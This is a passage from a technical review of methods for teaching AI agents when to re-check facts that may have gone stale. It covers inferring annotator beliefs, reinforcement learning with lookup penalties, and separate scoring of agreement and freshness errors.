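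*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) provides evidence that this can work with real people. Its method uses people's actions to infer what they expect those actions to do. In a computer game, the inferred beliefs explained players' actions better than the game's real rules did. Software then replaced each action with one that, under the real rules, would do what the player seemed to expect, and people played better. But a game gives evidence of a player's misunderstanding with every move, while a single staleness label reveals very little about what someone believes.

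The correction can go wrong if the agent's model of the annotators' error is wrong. If the annotators who switch at 3.8 hours know that prices last 24 hours, their c/L is 0.146 and they mind waiting more than the correction assumes. The agent would then override a real preference, treating it as a mistake. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studied this problem with simulated people, some of whom underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred preferences tended to grow with the difference between the assumed model's behaviour and the person's real behaviour. Small differences led to small errors, so a rough model of annotators may be good enough if it predicts their labels well at many gaps.

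Using labels to estimate an unrecorded change rate is riskier. If people underestimate differences between rates as much as participants did in Glaze and colleagues' moving-dot experiment, treating a twentyfold difference as threefold, the developer has to correct for this by expanding the differences between the rates people believe. A 10% error in the estimated belief then becomes an error of about 29% in the corrected rate. The developer also has to assume that people underestimate these differences as much for hotel prices as for moving dots, which no experiment has established.

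Researchers could ask annotators both what they believe and how bad each outcome would be for them, which would make most of this modelling unnecessary. The modelling is probably most useful for salvaging existing labels.

### Rewarding the agent from recorded changes

The agent could also learn from the facts directly, with no human judgement of staleness. It answers questions in a world where software records every change, and after each answer it receives

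reward = −L if the answer was out of date, and −c for each lookup

On average this rewards the same choices as the re-check rule, and people enter only through *c* and *L*.

Training of this kind has become common for forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about events, using only news published before a cutoff date. Once the outcome was known, the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to that outcome. Luck affects individual rewards, but the average reward is highest when the model reports its honest probability. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the mean squared error of the model's probabilities by 27%, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. "Will this price change before noon?" is also a forecasting question, so a similar model could supply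 *p* for facts with few past records.

Other work in 2026 has trained models to search for information as well as to forecast. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a small model search the web and read pages before predicting the outcome of more than 2,100 past betting-market questions. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) trained an agent to find the law in force at a given date. The agent learned to put dates in its searches without being told to. On one set of questions it made 502 dated queries, while other agents built on the same model made between 97 and 227.

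The training in *Supersede* (2026) comes closest to addressing staleness. A 3-billion-parameter model read a series of sessions in which one fact later changed, and it earned a reward of 1 only if its final answer gave the current value. Training ended early because every sampled answer had become correct. The model could not look anything up again, so it learned to prefer newer information but not when to look for it. If it could have looked things up without a penalty, the same reward would have taught it to do so every time.

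The penalty for lookups is therefore essential, but current penalties have little to do with users. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent receives a fixed penalty for each call judged unnecessary. The model's input includes the question and the call but not the time since the last lookup, so it could not distinguish a wasteful hotel lookup from a needed one. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls beyond one and a half times the number in a reference solution. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer screen, has a more suitable objective. It adds the agent's idle time to a penalty for each step wasted by looking too early or acting on an outdated screen. However, the penalty is the same for both mistakes, while a stale hotel price costs ten times as much as a lookup.

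No study described here combines recorded changes, lookups that count against the agent and penalties derived from users, so this approach too remains untested for staleness as a whole. Several simulated worlds could serve as training grounds, including ChurnBench, with its ledger, and *FutureSim* (2026), which replays real news day by day to agents that can search it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu and Gopal (2026) propose using their own tasks for training. In these tasks, a value changes after the agent has read it. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 clinic bookings unaided, 2 with a reminder to re-check and 15 when it was shown the new value. But it re-checked insurance policies without prompting and got all 10 claims right, so a developer would need a wide range of tasks to find out what an agent still has to learn.

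A simulated world can also reintroduce human beliefs. Singh and colleagues found no public data on how often software prices change, so they set ChurnBench's rate by professional judgement. An agent trained there would learn that judgement as if it were a fact. Training should use real records where they exist, or vary the rates so widely that the agent has to infer them from its own past lookups.

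Random outcomes make learning slow near the threshold. The two options at noon differ by only 1.8 cents on average, while a single direct answer costs either nothing or a dollar. The difference would take about 1,350 such conversations to reach two standard errors. Some training methods also add bias. GRPO, a popular one, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that a common version, which then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, distorts a model's probabilities when outcomes are partly random, and earlier work it cites found overconfidence. An overconfident agent that treated an 11.8% chance of a new price as 5% would answer from memory at noon. Turtel and colleagues kept the subtraction but left out the division.

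Reinforcement learning may also teach an agent a fixed habit. In another task by Ding and colleagues, an agent had to read data files of uncertain format and could test its assumptions first, for a penalty that varied from task to task. After ordinary training, it always tested, whatever the penalty. When it also received an estimate of each format's probability, it adapted to the penalty and its reward was slightly higher (0.268 against 0.259). This is a reason to give an agent that judges staleness *p* and the user's c/L as inputs, even when recorded changes provide the reward.

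### Scoring agreement and freshness separately

A developer who tries any of these methods needs a test that distinguishes correction from failure, and measuring agreement with people isn't enough. The table shows why by scoring four agents on the nine hotel queries. It uses Cheng and colleagues' normalized alignment rate to measure agreement with the annotators, and also gives the expected number of freshness errors, which are answers that were right when retrieved but wrong when given.

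| Agent | Agreement with labels | Freshness errors per 100 queries | Lookups per 100 queries | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 100% | 3.7 | 44 | 8.2 cents |
| Uses costs and records | 68% | 1.5 | 56 | 7.0 cents |
| Always looks | 50% | 0 | 100 | 10 cents |
| Never looks | 50% | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 cents |

The agent with the lowest cost agrees with people only 68% of the time, barely more than the best models on TicToc. Ranking agents by agreement would put it well behind the agent that copies the annotators' mistakes. Ranking them by freshness errors would favour the agent that always does a lookup, so the number of lookups should be reported with both scores.

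Each combination of the scores suggests a different next step:

| Agreement | Freshness errors | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Few | People judge these cases well and the agent has learned from them | Whether the test includes gaps near the threshold |
| High | Many | The agent has copied a shared error, or people accept the risk | What users say a wrong answer would cost them |
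| Low | Few | The agent is correcting people, or looking far too often | The number of lookups, especially for stable facts |
| Low | Many | The agent ignores time or misjudges change rates | Whether stating the elapsed time or the rate helps |

What counts as "few" or "many" errors should depend on the stakes. A developer could set the limit by calculating how many errors an agent would make if it followed the re-check rule and weighed errors against re-checks as users do.

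Both scores have to come from the same questions, which no current dataset allows. TicToc has labels but no record of changes, and ChurnBench has a record of changes but no labels. The quickest fix would be to show annotators a sample of ChurnBench's questions, along with the age of the data, and ask whether they would want a refresh. Also asking some of them how much they mind a stale answer compared with an unnecessary refresh would show how much of their disagreement with the agent comes from preferences.

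The test also requires the time at which the agent obtained each fact. Singh and colleagues take these times from the system's logs and use the earliest one when an answer combines several facts. Outsiders often can't get this information. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* tried to measure stale answers from four commercial search services and succeeded only with Anthropic's, which reports when it fetched each page. For the other three, apparently stale answers did not clearly outnumber mismatches on control questions, where staleness could not be the cause. Until a service reports retrieval times, only its developers can reliably count its freshness errors.
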